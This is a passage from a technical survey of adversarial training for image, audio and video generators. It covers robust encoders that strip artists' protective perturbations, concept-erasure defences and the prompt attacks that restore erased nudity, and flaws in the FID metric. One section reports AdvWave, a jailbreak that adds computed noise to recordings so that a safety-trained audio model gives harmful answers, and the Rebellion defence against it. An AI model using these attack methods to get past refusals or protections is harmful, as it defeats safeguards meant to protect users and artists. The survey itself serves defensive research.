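At t = 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio of a direction equals that direction's variance, ν. A direction with variance 4 carries four times as much signal as noise, and one with variance 0.25 carries only a quarter as much. To assist the helper networks, the encoder has to put useful information into the high-variance directions, which diffusion models seem to learn first.

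To measure the effect on generation, Yue and colleagues trained a separate text-to-image model on the codes of each autoencoder and scored how well its pictures followed their prompts. After 32,000 steps, the model scored 47.6 with an ordinary autoencoder and 60.9 with one of the same design trained to predict DINOv2 features from noisy codes. The full method averaged 63.9 on three such benchmarks, 2.2 points above the strongest earlier autoencoder in the main comparison. It also reconstructed pictures more accurately than the widely used FLUX.1 autoencoder (an LPIPS of 0.035 against 0.051). Unlike SRL-VAE, however, it needed a new generator for each new autoencoder. Training against random noise is also much weaker than training against changes found by an inner search, so these gains do not imply resistance to doctored photographs.

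Making codes more stable can also reduce quality if done crudely. The usual way to make them less sensitive is to pull them harder towards a bell curve. According to *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), this leaves less room for detail in the code and blurs the reconstructions. The paper instead proposes varying the amount of noise with the decoder's local sensitivity.

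### The perturbations that artists add

The protection tools in the robustness tests rely on the encoder's sensitivity to faint perturbations, so an encoder that is unaffected by such perturbations is also unaffected by the ones artists add to protect their work.

Removing the protections takes little work. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, kept the decoder of Stable Diffusion frozen and retrained the encoder on about 2,000 ordinary photographs with random noise added. The new encoder learned to give each noisy photograph the same code that the original encoder gives the clean version. This is close to the design of SRL-VAE without the inner search. Training took about an hour on one graphics card and used no protected pictures. The researchers then edited pictures protected by each of six methods and measured the FID between these edits and edits of the clean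 originals. The FID fell for all six methods, for example from 69.9 to 33.7 for PhotoGuard and from 78.8 to 27.9 for AdvPaint. The smallest improvement was for SDS, from 42.6 to 30.6. The edits still differed from those of clean pictures, so some of the protection may have survived.

Artists have good reason to object to more robust encoders. An artist has to choose a protection before publishing and cannot change it on copies that others have already downloaded, while anyone who wants to imitate the work can wait for a better encoder. The protection can also fail without anyone intending harm. Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary user may pick an editing tool built on a different model from the one the protection targeted. If a large company shipped a robust encoder as standard, it could strip the protection from pictures published years earlier, whether or not their owners agreed.

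There is also a case for fixing the encoder, because the weakness that lets painters protect their work from imitation also lets a stranger spoil or steer someone's legitimate edit of a photograph found online. The protections were already failing, too. Xue and Chen purified protected pictures with a pixel-space diffusion model. For pictures protected with the method of Liang and colleagues, this lowered the FID of later edits from 297 to 161, slightly better than the 166 for unprotected pictures. Peng and colleagues argue that researchers should know how weak the protections are, so that people don't rely on them.

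One recent protection may be harder to remove. *VOID* (2026) describes an attack on its own method that retrains the encoder, decoder and denoising network together, back-propagating through 15 denoising steps and using about 79 GB of graphics memory. The retraining made no progress for more than 70 steps, and the final edits were still badly blurred. This is encouraging for artists, but the designers of the protection tested only one kind of retraining, and given the record of earlier protections, it seems wise to wait for outsiders to try. On present evidence, a protective perturbation is best treated as a temporary obstacle to imitation.

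### Encoders and models for sound

A neural audio codec compresses a recording into a sequence of discrete codes, often in several layers, each of which adds detail that the previous ones missed. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) tested whether placing such a codec in front of a speech recogniser would remove an attacker's perturbation. Using few layers removes more of the perturbation but damages the speech, while using many preserves both. The number of layers that seemed best depended on whether the attacker took the codec into account when searching for a perturbation.

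The clearest example of worst-case training for an audio model is Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion* (a different team from the Huang and colleagues who trained a robust classifier with a diffusion model's activations). Their model, Qwen2-Audio, listens to a spoken question and answers in text. Ordinary training on safety examples taught it to refuse harmful questions, but an attack called AdvWave could still get answers by adding a few seconds of specially computed noise to the recording. Huang and colleagues noticed that the noise shifted the model's internal activations, and decided to train against the worst such shift:

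$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\alpha f_{\epsilon}(w;\,\text{safety data})+(1-\alpha)f(w;\,\text{ordinary data})$$

Here w is the model's weights, f is the training loss and ε is the shift, whose length may not exceed ρ. The inner search takes one gradient step and affects only the safety term. The safety data were 1,000 harmful questions with reasoned, safe answers. The ordinary data were 2,000 mathematics and general questions, which serve as a retain set. A speech synthesiser converted the text questions in both sets to audio. In the table, the upper rows give the share of harmful answers and the lower rows give the share of correct answers to ordinary questions.

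| | Ordinary safety training | Rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, reworded questions | 50.6% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, AdvWave with 3 seconds of noise | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers, AdvWave with 12 seconds of noise | 90% | 32.5% |
| Correct answers, mathematics | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| Correct answers, biology | 43.6% | 46.1% |

Robustness did not lower the model's scores, at least on these two subjects. With 12 seconds of noise, 65% of the trained model's answers still began with "Sure", as the attacker wanted, but about half of those went on to refuse. Raising the limit on the shift to ten times the standard value lowered the biology score to 38.7% and left the model about as vulnerable to the three-second attack as ordinary training had.

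There is little evidence for models that generate sound. Rebellion produces text, so its scores measure whether answers are correct and harmless, not the quality of generated sound. It also trains against shifts inside the model rather than perturbed recordings. The codec study measured speech recognition. In principle, the SRL-VAE recipe would carry over to sound, since a codec should also reproduce its input. A trainer could search for inaudible changes that spoil the reconstruction, keep the codes close to the original ones and freeze the decoder. It is unknown whether listeners would notice the difference in the output.

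## Adversarial training against prompts that restore removed content

Image generators learn from pictures gathered from the web, so many of them can draw nudity, imitate a living painter or reproduce a real person's face. Developers can retrain a model on cleaned data, but that takes a great deal of computation. They can also filter the generator's output, but filters miss some of the pictures they should stop. A third option is concept erasure, in which developers fine-tune the finished generator until it no longer produces the chosen content, and try to leave everything else as it was.

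Erasure usually holds for the prompts used in training, but the content often returns when someone alters the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested a version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 from which ESD, a widely used erasure method, had removed nudity. An automatic search for altered prompts still made the model produce nude images 73.24% of the time. To prevent this, they ran a similar search during erasure and trained the model on the prompts it found.

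### Why plain erasure leaves gaps

ESD trains the denoising network to steer away from the concept. For a prompt c_e that names the concept, it computes a target ε* from a frozen copy of the original model, whose weights are θ₀:

$$\epsilon^{*}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\varnothing)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\varnothing)\big],\qquad \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_e)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c_e)-\epsilon^{*}\big\|^2$$

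Here ∅ is the empty prompt and η sets the strength. Suppose that, for one number in the code, the original model predicts 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept. With η = 1 the target is −0.1, which is 0.3 below the empty-prompt prediction, the same distance that the concept prediction is above it.

The loss covers only the words in c_e. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) erased the word "nudity" with ESD and compared the model's noise predictions before and after. The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked" but little for the related words "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Even without an attack, the erased model produced nude pictures for 20.42% of the test prompts.

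### AdvUnlearn's two-level objective

AdvUnlearn, the method that Zhang and colleagues built, searches for a slightly altered prompt that makes the current model behave as the original did when asked for the concept. The search compares the two models' noise predictions at single denoising steps, so it needs neither a finished picture nor a nudity detector. The erasure loss then uses the altered prompt c* in place of the plain one, and the cycle repeats on the updated model:

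$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta,c^{*})\qquad\text{such that}\qquad c^{*}=\arg\min_{c'\text{ near }c_e}\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c')$$

In adversarial training of classifiers, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. AdvUnlearn gives each side its own loss because their aims are not exact opposites. The attacker tries to restore the original content, while the defender trains the prediction to match the ESD target. *R.A.C.E* (2024) applied adversarial training to erasure at about the same time, with its own search, because existing searches took too much computation to repeat throughout training.

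Zhang and colleagues first ran the scheme with the plain ESD loss. Attack success fell by about 30 points, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48 and pictures for harmless prompts looked clearly less real. Their explanation is that the ESD loss contains nothing that rewards good pictures, so quality suffers once the search puts more pressure on it. They added a second term:

$$\ell_u(\theta,c^{*})=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^{*})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t|\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t|\tilde c)\big\|^2$$

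The prompts c̃ come from the retain set, 243 phrases of the form "a photo of" followed by an ordinary object. A language model removed any phrase related to the erased concept. Each update draws five of the remaining phrases and keeps the model's predictions for them close to those of the frozen original. The weight γ was 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

### From the denoising network to the text encoder

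The table shows results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The test attack used a different search from the one used in training, and FID was calculated on 10,000 images generated from captions of everyday photographs.

| Version | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| Plain erasure (ESD) | Denoising network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
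| Adversarial training, no retain set | Denoising network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| Adversarial training with retain set | Denoising network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Plain erasure (ESD) | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Adversarial training with retain set | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Using the retain set with the denoising network restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the robustness. The resulting model was only about eight points harder to attack than one trained with plain erasure.

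Zhang and colleagues then moved the training to the text encoder, which trains faster because it has fewer parameters and can be reused in other generators. Plain erasure of the encoder gave the lowest attack success rate in the table, but with a poor FID of 59.10. An encoder that garbles most prompts is hard to attack but of little use, so a low attack success rate has to be judged together with a quality score. Adversarial training with the retain set lowered FID to 19.34 and kept attack success at 21.13%, less than a third of the rate for plain erasure of the denoising network.

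FID misses some of the damage because it compares sets of images without checking them against their prompts. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.311 for the original model to 0.302 after plain erasure and 0.290 after adversarial training. Some loss of this kind would be expected from changing the text encoder.

Nudity was the hardest case. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough to erase styles and objects, but nudity needed many more layers. After the method erased Van Gogh's style, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 36% for ESD, and FID was 16.96, better than ESD's 18.71. For churches, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 60% for ESD, and FID was again better.

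The hardened encoder also worked in other generators without further training, but it worked less well in those that differed more from its original generator. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, it cut attack success from 95.74% to 16.20%. In DreamShaper, a customised Stable Diffusion model, it cut attack success only from 90.14% to 61.27%, and FID rose from 23.01 to 27.40.

### Training time and an unseen attack

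The search takes up most of the training time. With 30 search steps, each update took 78.57 seconds on one graphics card, or about 22 hours for the 1,000 updates. A one-step search cut this to 12.13 seconds per update and about three and a half hours in total, but attack success rose to 28.87% and FID to 19.92. This loss of robustness was moderate, whereas one-step training of classifiers sometimes fails completely against stronger attacks.

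A more successful kind of attack learns a new text vector from pictures of the erased concept and puts it into the prompt, so it is not limited to existing words. It succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity and between 24% and 48% of the time for the five other concepts tested. Three attacks that had to use real words succeeded at most 21.13% of the time. The difference matters mainly for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can enter a vector, which website users normally can't do.

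### STEREO and AEGIS

STEREO (Srivatsan et al., 2025) does much more searching for adversarial prompts before the final erasure. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes the method as having two stages. The first collects strong adversarial prompts by alternating between searching and erasing, so each new prompt has to get past a model that already resists the earlier ones. The second fine-tunes the model once against the collected prompts.

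This wider search made STEREO much more resistant than AdvUnlearn to the text-vector attack. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn 49.3% of the time and from STEREO 0.7% of the time. For Van Gogh's style, the rates were 44% and 4%. *SuMa* (2025) also reports that STEREO withstands this attack while R.A.C.E. does not, but adds that STEREO's robustness reduces image quality.

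AEGIS changes what the model steers away from. ESD and AdvUnlearn compute their targets from a single word such as "nudity", which may lie at the edge of a family of related meanings. AEGIS runs a second search to find a text vector near the middle of that family, and computes the target from it instead. In a preliminary test, the new target lowered ESD's attack success from 76.05% to 26.06%, and AdvUnlearn's from 64.79% to 5.63%. However, the 64.79% matches the denoising-network version of AdvUnlearn, and the text-encoder version had already reached 21.13%, so the improvement over the best AdvUnlearn is smaller.

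AEGIS also does without a retain set. Li, Li and colleagues argue that retain prompts bring in the bias of whichever dataset they come from and can lead a model to relearn what it should have lost. Instead, they penalise distance from the original weights:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\tilde c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t|c^{*})-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t|\tilde c)\big\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2\Big]$$

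Here z_t is the noisy code, c* is the adversarial prompt, and the target prediction ε_θ₀(z_t|c̃) is computed from the searched vector with the ESD formula. The penalty pulls every weight back towards its starting value, which often works against the erasure. AEGIS therefore removes the part of the pull that opposes the erasure and keeps the rest. If the erasure moves two weights by (1, 0) and the penalty would move them by (−0.5, 1), AEGIS changes the penalty's move to (0, 1). Li, Li and colleagues report FID and CLIP scores equal to or better than those of strong earlier methods. Keeping the weights close to their starting values doesn't guarantee that the model will behave similarly, because a small change to a sensitive weight can alter many pictures.

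### Damage to unrelated content

More thorough erasure tends to remove other content too. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with several methods. They measured the damage with CMMD, a distance between the images that the original and erased models generate from the same ordinary captions. A low value means that erasure changed these images little.

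| Method | Success of altered prompts | Success of learned text vectors | Change in ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE (a direct weight edit) | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| DUO (preference training) | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| Push–pull anchoring | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

STEREO resisted altered prompts far better than any other method, but it changed ordinary pictures ten times as much as the next worst method. Strong resistance doesn't always come with large changes to ordinary pictures, since DUO resisted the text-vector attack best and altered ordinary pictures less than ESD did.

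Lee and colleagues found a similar loss of image quality in two other methods. RECE includes adversarial training in a direct weight edit, and SalUn retrains only the most influential weights. The altered-prompt attack succeeded 74.65% of the time against ESD, 21.83% against RECE and 9.80% against SalUn. FID was 3.91 for ESD, 29.65 for RECE and 11.33 for SalUn.

Xiang and colleagues saw much milder damage. In their test, the FID of ordinary pictures was 14.0 for the original model, 15.7 after STEREO had removed nudity, and 14.5 after RECE. The results may differ partly because FID usually compares generated pictures with real photographs, while Chatthee and colleagues compared them with the original model's output. A model that draws a different but equally realistic kitchen does well on the first comparison and badly on the second. That probably can't explain a CMMD of 139, and the two teams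 may also have run STEREO differently.

Concepts similar to the erased one are the hardest to protect. Erasing Barack Obama may leave pictures of toilets and trains intact but degrade those of Will Smith, and a retain set of ordinary objects does not prevent this. Chatthee and colleagues attribute the damage more to the erasure loss than to the adversarial search. They suggest that STEREO's second stage uses older losses that push the concept's representation too far. Their own loss also pushes the representation away from its old position, but penalises any loss of more than 60% of its original similarity to a generic term such as "person". They propose combining this loss with STEREO's search, which would be a good test of their explanation.

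### Erasure without an adversarial search

Text-based defences block prompts that restore a removed concept but leave the model able to generate it, and no search over prompts can fix this. Xiang and colleagues tested whether they could recover nudity through the denoising process without any text. They succeeded 42.4% of the time with the original model, 44.9% with AdvUnlearn and 47.5% with STEREO, the last two of which had been adversarially trained.

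Their method, VisualErase, trains on pairs of pictures instead of adversarial prompts. One picture shows the concept, and in the other an editing model has removed it, for example by adding clothes or replacing a celebrity's face with an invented one. For a noisy version z_t of the first picture's code, they work out which noise prediction would lead to the second picture's code, z_ref:

$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;z_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

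For example, with √ᾱ_t = 0.8 and √(1−ᾱ_t) = 0.6, if one number in the code is 1 and the noise is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If that number is 0 in the edited picture, the network's target noise prediction is 1.1/0.6, or about 1.83, because removing that much noise leaves 0. The network learns this target both with the prompt and with an empty one. A retain term keeps the network's predictions on the edited pictures close to the original model's.

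In the experiments with Van Gogh's style, the text-free test still had a 66% success rate after training with the prompt alone. Adding the empty prompt reduced that rate to zero but raised FID to 22.0, and adding the retain term then lowered FID to 14.7. The finished model resisted all seven attacks. Training took 14.2 minutes, compared with 30 for STEREO on the same graphics card. Xiang also led the work on the text-free test, so VisualErase may do better on that test than on another team's attack.

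The same experiments show how much attack success rates depend on what judges the images. The altered-prompt search succeeded against AdvUnlearn 0.7% of the time, compared with 21.13% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Xiang and colleagues had replaced the usual nudity detector, which often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, with a vision-language model. In their tests, the attack also succeeded against the original model only 39.8% of the time, so the two papers' rates aren't comparable. VisualErase sometimes produces a censor-like blur where the model would have drawn nudity.

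HiRM, a method by Lee and colleagues, uses neither the search nor the retain set. It changes only the first block of the text encoder but computes its loss at the last block, where the encoder has combined the meanings of the words. For nudity, one version pushes the last block's output towards random vectors, and another pushes it towards a "safe" vector, made by subtracting the difference between prompts with and without the word "naked". The altered-prompt attack succeeded 22.54% of the time against the first version and 19.01% against the second, compared with 78.17% against the original model. Training needed only 1.6 GB of memory.

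### Transformer and flow-based image models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which uses an older type of denoising network called a U-Net. Newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev use transformers trained with flow matching, and they lack the separate text-reading layers that many erasure methods edit.

FLUX.1-dev has two text encoders, CLIP and T5. Lee and colleagues replaced only the CLIP encoder, using the one that HiRM had hardened for Stable Diffusion. On a collection of adversarial prompts, the share that produced nudity fell from 87–88% to 38–44%. In Stable Diffusion, the same encoder had reduced the share to about 2% or less. The unchanged T5 encoder probably accounts for much of the difference. Adding the hardened encoder to EraseAnything, which changes FLUX's denoising network, cut the rate from 24–29% to 1–3% without changing how well the images matched their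 prompts.

Chatthee and colleagues tested erasing three concepts from FLUX. ESD removed all of them but scored 1,511.69 on CMMD, where lower is better, and after it erased Mickey Mouse, Donald Duck no longer looked right. Push–pull anchoring left the concepts detectable in 1% of images and scored 239.61. Neither comparison included AdvUnlearn, STEREO or AEGIS, so the gains from adversarial erasure described above were measured on U-Net models.

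### Erasure in video generators

A video generator has to keep the removed concept out of every frame, and an average over the clip can hide a failure. Suppose a detector is 95% confident that the concept appears in each of 4 frames of an 81-frame clip and 2% confident for each of the others. The average confidence is about 7%, which looks like success, although anyone watching would see the concept. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the worst frame and the average the reactivation gap, which is 88 percentage points in this example.

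The content also takes shape gradually. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *CleanVideo* that a concept is absent in the early denoising steps, then forms in regions that differ from frame to frame. A fixed correction can therefore miss the concept or blur unrelated parts of the scene. Fine-tuning is also resource-intensive. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VideoEraser* that many systems combine a base model with others that fill in the frames between its keyframes, so developers would have to fine-tune several models together.

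VideoEraser suppresses a concept without changing the model's weights. It finds the words in a prompt that point to the concept, removes the concept's direction from their text vectors, and steers each denoising step away from the concept while keeping neighbouring frames consistent. Xu and colleagues call the steering "adversarial-resilient", but it isn't adversarial training because the model doesn't learn from attacks.

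In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared their method, CLEAR, with three others on ten kinds of object. T2VUnlearning fine-tunes the model, while NegPrompt, SAFREE and CLEAR intervene only during generation. The table gives the share of frames that still showed the object and an automatic image-quality score (higher is better).

| Method | CogVideoX-2B, frames | CogVideoX-2B, quality | Wan2.2-5B, frames | Wan2.2-5B, quality |
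|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.2% | 0.5505 | 61.8% | 0.6910 |
| NegPrompt | 26.9% | 0.5106 | 54.3% | 0.6644 |
| SAFREE | 14.6% | 0.4522 | 28.1% | 0.6304 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.4% | 0.3907 | 24.5% | 0.6652 |
| CLEAR | 7.1% | 0.4683 | 12.8% | 0.7025 |

Fine-tuning damaged the smaller model badly and the larger one only slightly. CLEAR separates the activations of one text-encoder layer into many sparse features and subtracts those tied to the concept being removed. One number sets the strength of the subtraction. Raising it from 10 to 12 cut the share of frames with nudity from 11.1% to 3.2%, but also lowered the score for how well the video matched its prompt from 0.1754 to 0.0933.

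CleanVideo adds small modules to a frozen generator and trains them to replace the unwanted concept with a harmless substitute, such as clothes for nudity. Three gates control each correction, based on the picture so far, the denoising step and the prompt. The module multiplies their values, so gates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 allow about 4% of the correction. This reduces unintended changes to harmless videos. On CogVideoX-2B, motion smoothness barely changed (0.8724 to 0.8682), while the image-quality score fell from 0.6121 to 0.5782.

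FADE removed 16 concepts at once from Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator. It first edits the weights with a formula and then trains a small adapter for each concept. One loss term looks only at the k frames that leak most, where δ_f is the erasure error in frame f:

$$L_{\text{max-leak}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{top-}k}\delta_f$$

This is the closest any of these video methods comes to an inner search, but it only picks the worst frames of a given clip and doesn't search for a worse prompt. Each adapter is also trained to have no effect on prompts for the other erased concepts, so that the adapters don't interfere. The rate of recognisable objects fell from 77.8% to 4.9%, compared with 15.5% for VideoEraser, the best of eight earlier methods. FVD, a video counterpart of FID, rose from 147.3 to 158.8, compared with 203.4 for VideoEraser. Without the frame-dependent part, the clip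 average hardly changed but the reactivation gap tripled.

None of these video methods searches for adversarial prompts during training. CleanVideo comes closest on the text side by training on paraphrases and indirect references to the concept written by a language model. These cover many wordings but not the worst-case ones. On HunyuanVideo, a collection of adversarial prompts produced nudity in 61.6% of videos before erasure and 7.9% after. When attackers optimised their inputs against CleanVideo on CogVideoX-2B, 22% and 28% of the results were unsafe, compared with 27% and 33% for T2VUnlearning. Those rates assume that the modules stay in place, but anyone who has downloaded the model can remove them.

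## Measuring whether output quality survived

Adversarial training can make a generator's ordinary images less detailed, less varied or less faithful to their prompts. Most studies check for this damage with FID, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images. FID responds to some of these changes but hardly at all to others, and a higher score doesn't show which occurred.

### What a single FID figure hides

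Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 across real photographs. If training has made the generated pictures too alike, with a standard deviation of 0.8, this feature adds 0.04 to FID. If the model instead produces stray clutter and the standard deviation is 1.2, the feature also adds 0.04. FID does not show the direction of the difference, as Chen points out in *What FID Hides* (2026), and it stays the same when the two sets of pictures are swapped.

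Sharpness and variety can also affect FID in opposite directions. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) varied a setting of StyleGANv2, a GAN that generates faces. A value of 0.7 pulls every face towards an average one, which left the fewest artefacts but made the faces more alike. FID was worst at that value, at 21.81, compared with 2.65 at 1.0 and 9.31 at 1.3. The CIFAR-10 model that Briglia and colleagues trained lost both detail and variety, and its rise in FID from 7.2 to 28.68 doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

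FID probably understates lost detail. Its features come from Inception, a classifier trained to recognise objects, and blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change the correct label. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) explains that such training teaches a network to ignore texture and sharpness, which people care about. FID also doesn't use the prompts. If dog and cat prompts were equally common, a generator that drew good cats for every dog prompt and good dogs for every cat prompt would get the same score as if it had matched the same images to the right prompts.

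A fault confined to a few prompts barely changes FID. Suppose training damages 1% of the pictures, shifting one feature by three standard deviations. The mean moves by 0.03 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.04, so the feature adds about 0.003 to FID. The same fault in every picture would add 9, or about 3,200 times as much. A concept eraser that spoils portraits of a few politicians could therefore get an excellent FID on captions of everyday scenes.

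Very different sets of pictures can also share a mean and covariance, the only statistics FID uses. Chen adjusted 512 pictures of noise until these statistics matched ImageNet's. The noise scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs.

### Why scores from different studies don't compare

Real photographs can score as badly as 58.6 because FID depends on the number of pictures. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million separate entries, and estimating them from a small sample introduces chance errors that raise the FID. When Chen compared two sets of real CIFAR-10 pictures, FID was 24.3 with 2,000 pictures in each set and 1.99 with 25,000, so it was almost inversely proportional to the sample size.

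The studies of adversarial training used very different sample sizes. Briglia and colleagues report using 50,000 images to test their invariant loss on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 images from COCO captions. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* tested its encoder on 5,000 COCO photographs. The right-hand column shows Chen's result scaled to each sample size.

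| Study | Pictures | Reference set | Rough score of two equally large sets of real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briglia and colleagues | 50,000 | CIFAR-10 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | COCO | 5 |
| *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* | 5,000 | COCO | 10 |

These floors are only illustrations and can't simply be subtracted from the scores. The encoder test gave 7.92, below its floor, probably because it compared photographs with their own reconstructions and much of the chance error cancelled. The original encoder, with its weights unchanged, scored 8.79 on the 5,000 COCO photographs and 3.71 on 50,000 from ImageNet. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) found a distance of about 8.1 between CIFAR-10's training and test pictures at 10,000 images, more than Chen's figures would suggest.

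Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the bias differs between models, so one can beat another merely because its bias is smaller, even when both are scored on the same number of pictures. To avoid this, they extrapolate the score to an infinite number of pictures. FID also depends on the software used. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes tests by Parmar and colleagues, who found that common libraries shrink pictures in different ways and that such choices can change FID greatly.

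FID scores for the same method can differ widely between studies. For erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues report an FID of 18.18 for ESD and 33.62 for SalUn, while Lee and colleagues report 3.91 and 11.33. The two teams probably used different reference images, since 3.91 is far below the 16.70 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the unmodified generator. Both teams still found ESD better than SalUn. It is much safer to compare scores within one study than between studies.

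Generating 50,000 pictures for every test takes a lot of computation, so a measure that needs fewer would help. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, project the features of both sets onto M random directions u, sort the n values in each set, and compare the sorted lists:

$$\mathrm{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\mathrm{sort}(u_i^{\top}X)_j-\mathrm{sort}(u_i^{\top}Y)_j\big|^2$$

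The lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 2, 2 have the same mean, but comparing them entry by entry shows that the second lacks variety. MIND distinguished generated pictures from real ones with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also better at ranking sets of photographs by their share of stray portraits, which ranged from 1% to 10%. These stray portraits resemble a fault confined to a few prompts.

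### Fooling FID, and the R-FID replacement

Inception is an ordinary classifier, so tiny changes to a picture can drastically alter the features it extracts. Alfarra and colleagues used 100 gradient steps to push the features of ImageNet photographs as far as possible from their original values, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people can't see. FID between the photographs and their altered copies rose from 0 to 7,929. The researchers also adjusted random noise until its features matched those of real photographs, and the noise had an FID of 1.05.

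Their replacement, R-FID, uses the same formula with a version of Inception that they trained adversarially. Under the 0.01 attack, the more robust of their two versions gave 4.5 instead of 7,929. Under an attack three times as large it gave 264.6, so its protection is limited. R-FID still responded to visible damage, rising from 16.7 to 198.3 as stronger noise was added to ImageNet and from 15.5 to 89.1 as blur increased.

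R-FID could be useful for testing a generator under attack, because a faint trace of the attack in the output might inflate ordinary FID without visibly degrading the image. But it doesn't separate sharpness from variety. The cleaner but more uniform StyleGANv2 faces still scored worse, at 119.9 against 113.8. R-FID also relies on means and covariances, so very different sets of images can in principle share a score.

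FID is also a poor substitute for a robustness test. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied purification, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean attacked pictures. Purification lowered the FID between the attacked and clean sets, but across methods and numbers of steps, a lower FID did not consistently go with higher accuracy under attack.

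Purification moved individual pictures further from their originals, however. In one CIFAR-10 test, the distance between attacked pictures and their clean originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Two sets can therefore become more alike while the pictures in them become less like their originals, which matters to someone editing a particular photograph.

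### Training a generator to lower the distance

FID becomes even less trustworthy when a developer trains on it. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) introduced FD-loss, which fine-tunes a finished generator to reduce the Fréchet distance directly. One generator reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet in a single sampling step, lower than the 1.68 that Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *AdvFD* for 50,000 real validation photographs.

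Gao and colleagues showed how a generator can exploit the Fréchet distance, a practice they call Fréchet hacking. They froze a generator and optimized one noise pattern, added to all its pictures, solely to lower FID. The noise was plainly visible, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. In another test, they trained a generator to reduce the distance between Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 updates, that distance fell by 29.4%, while the distance between CLIP features rose by 8.5%.

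Their fix adds a feature network that keeps learning. The generator's updates reduce the distance, and the feature network's updates increase it, which exposes differences that the fixed networks miss. (This is adversarial in the GAN sense, with no search for bad inputs.) The feature network could cheat by making all its features larger, since doubling them multiplies the distance by four. Gao and colleagues therefore rescale the features ψ(x) with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real pictures' features:

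$$\bar\psi(x)=\big(\psi(x)-\mu\big)\,(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Any common rescaling now largely cancels. Without this step, one generator's FID was 10.69, compared with 1.00 for plain FD-loss and 0.79 for the full method.

To check for hacking, they also measured distances with three feature networks that training had not used, on a scale where real photographs score 1. For a mid-sized generator, the fix lowered this score from 5.46 to 3.20, but lowered FID only from 0.77 to 0.73. On this scale the improved generator was still more than three times as far from the reference as real photographs were, although its FID was less than half of theirs. A milder form of the same problem arises when a developer uses FID to choose the weight of a stability term, so the final test needs at least one measure that was not used in training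 or tuning.

### Measures for detail, variety and prompt agreement

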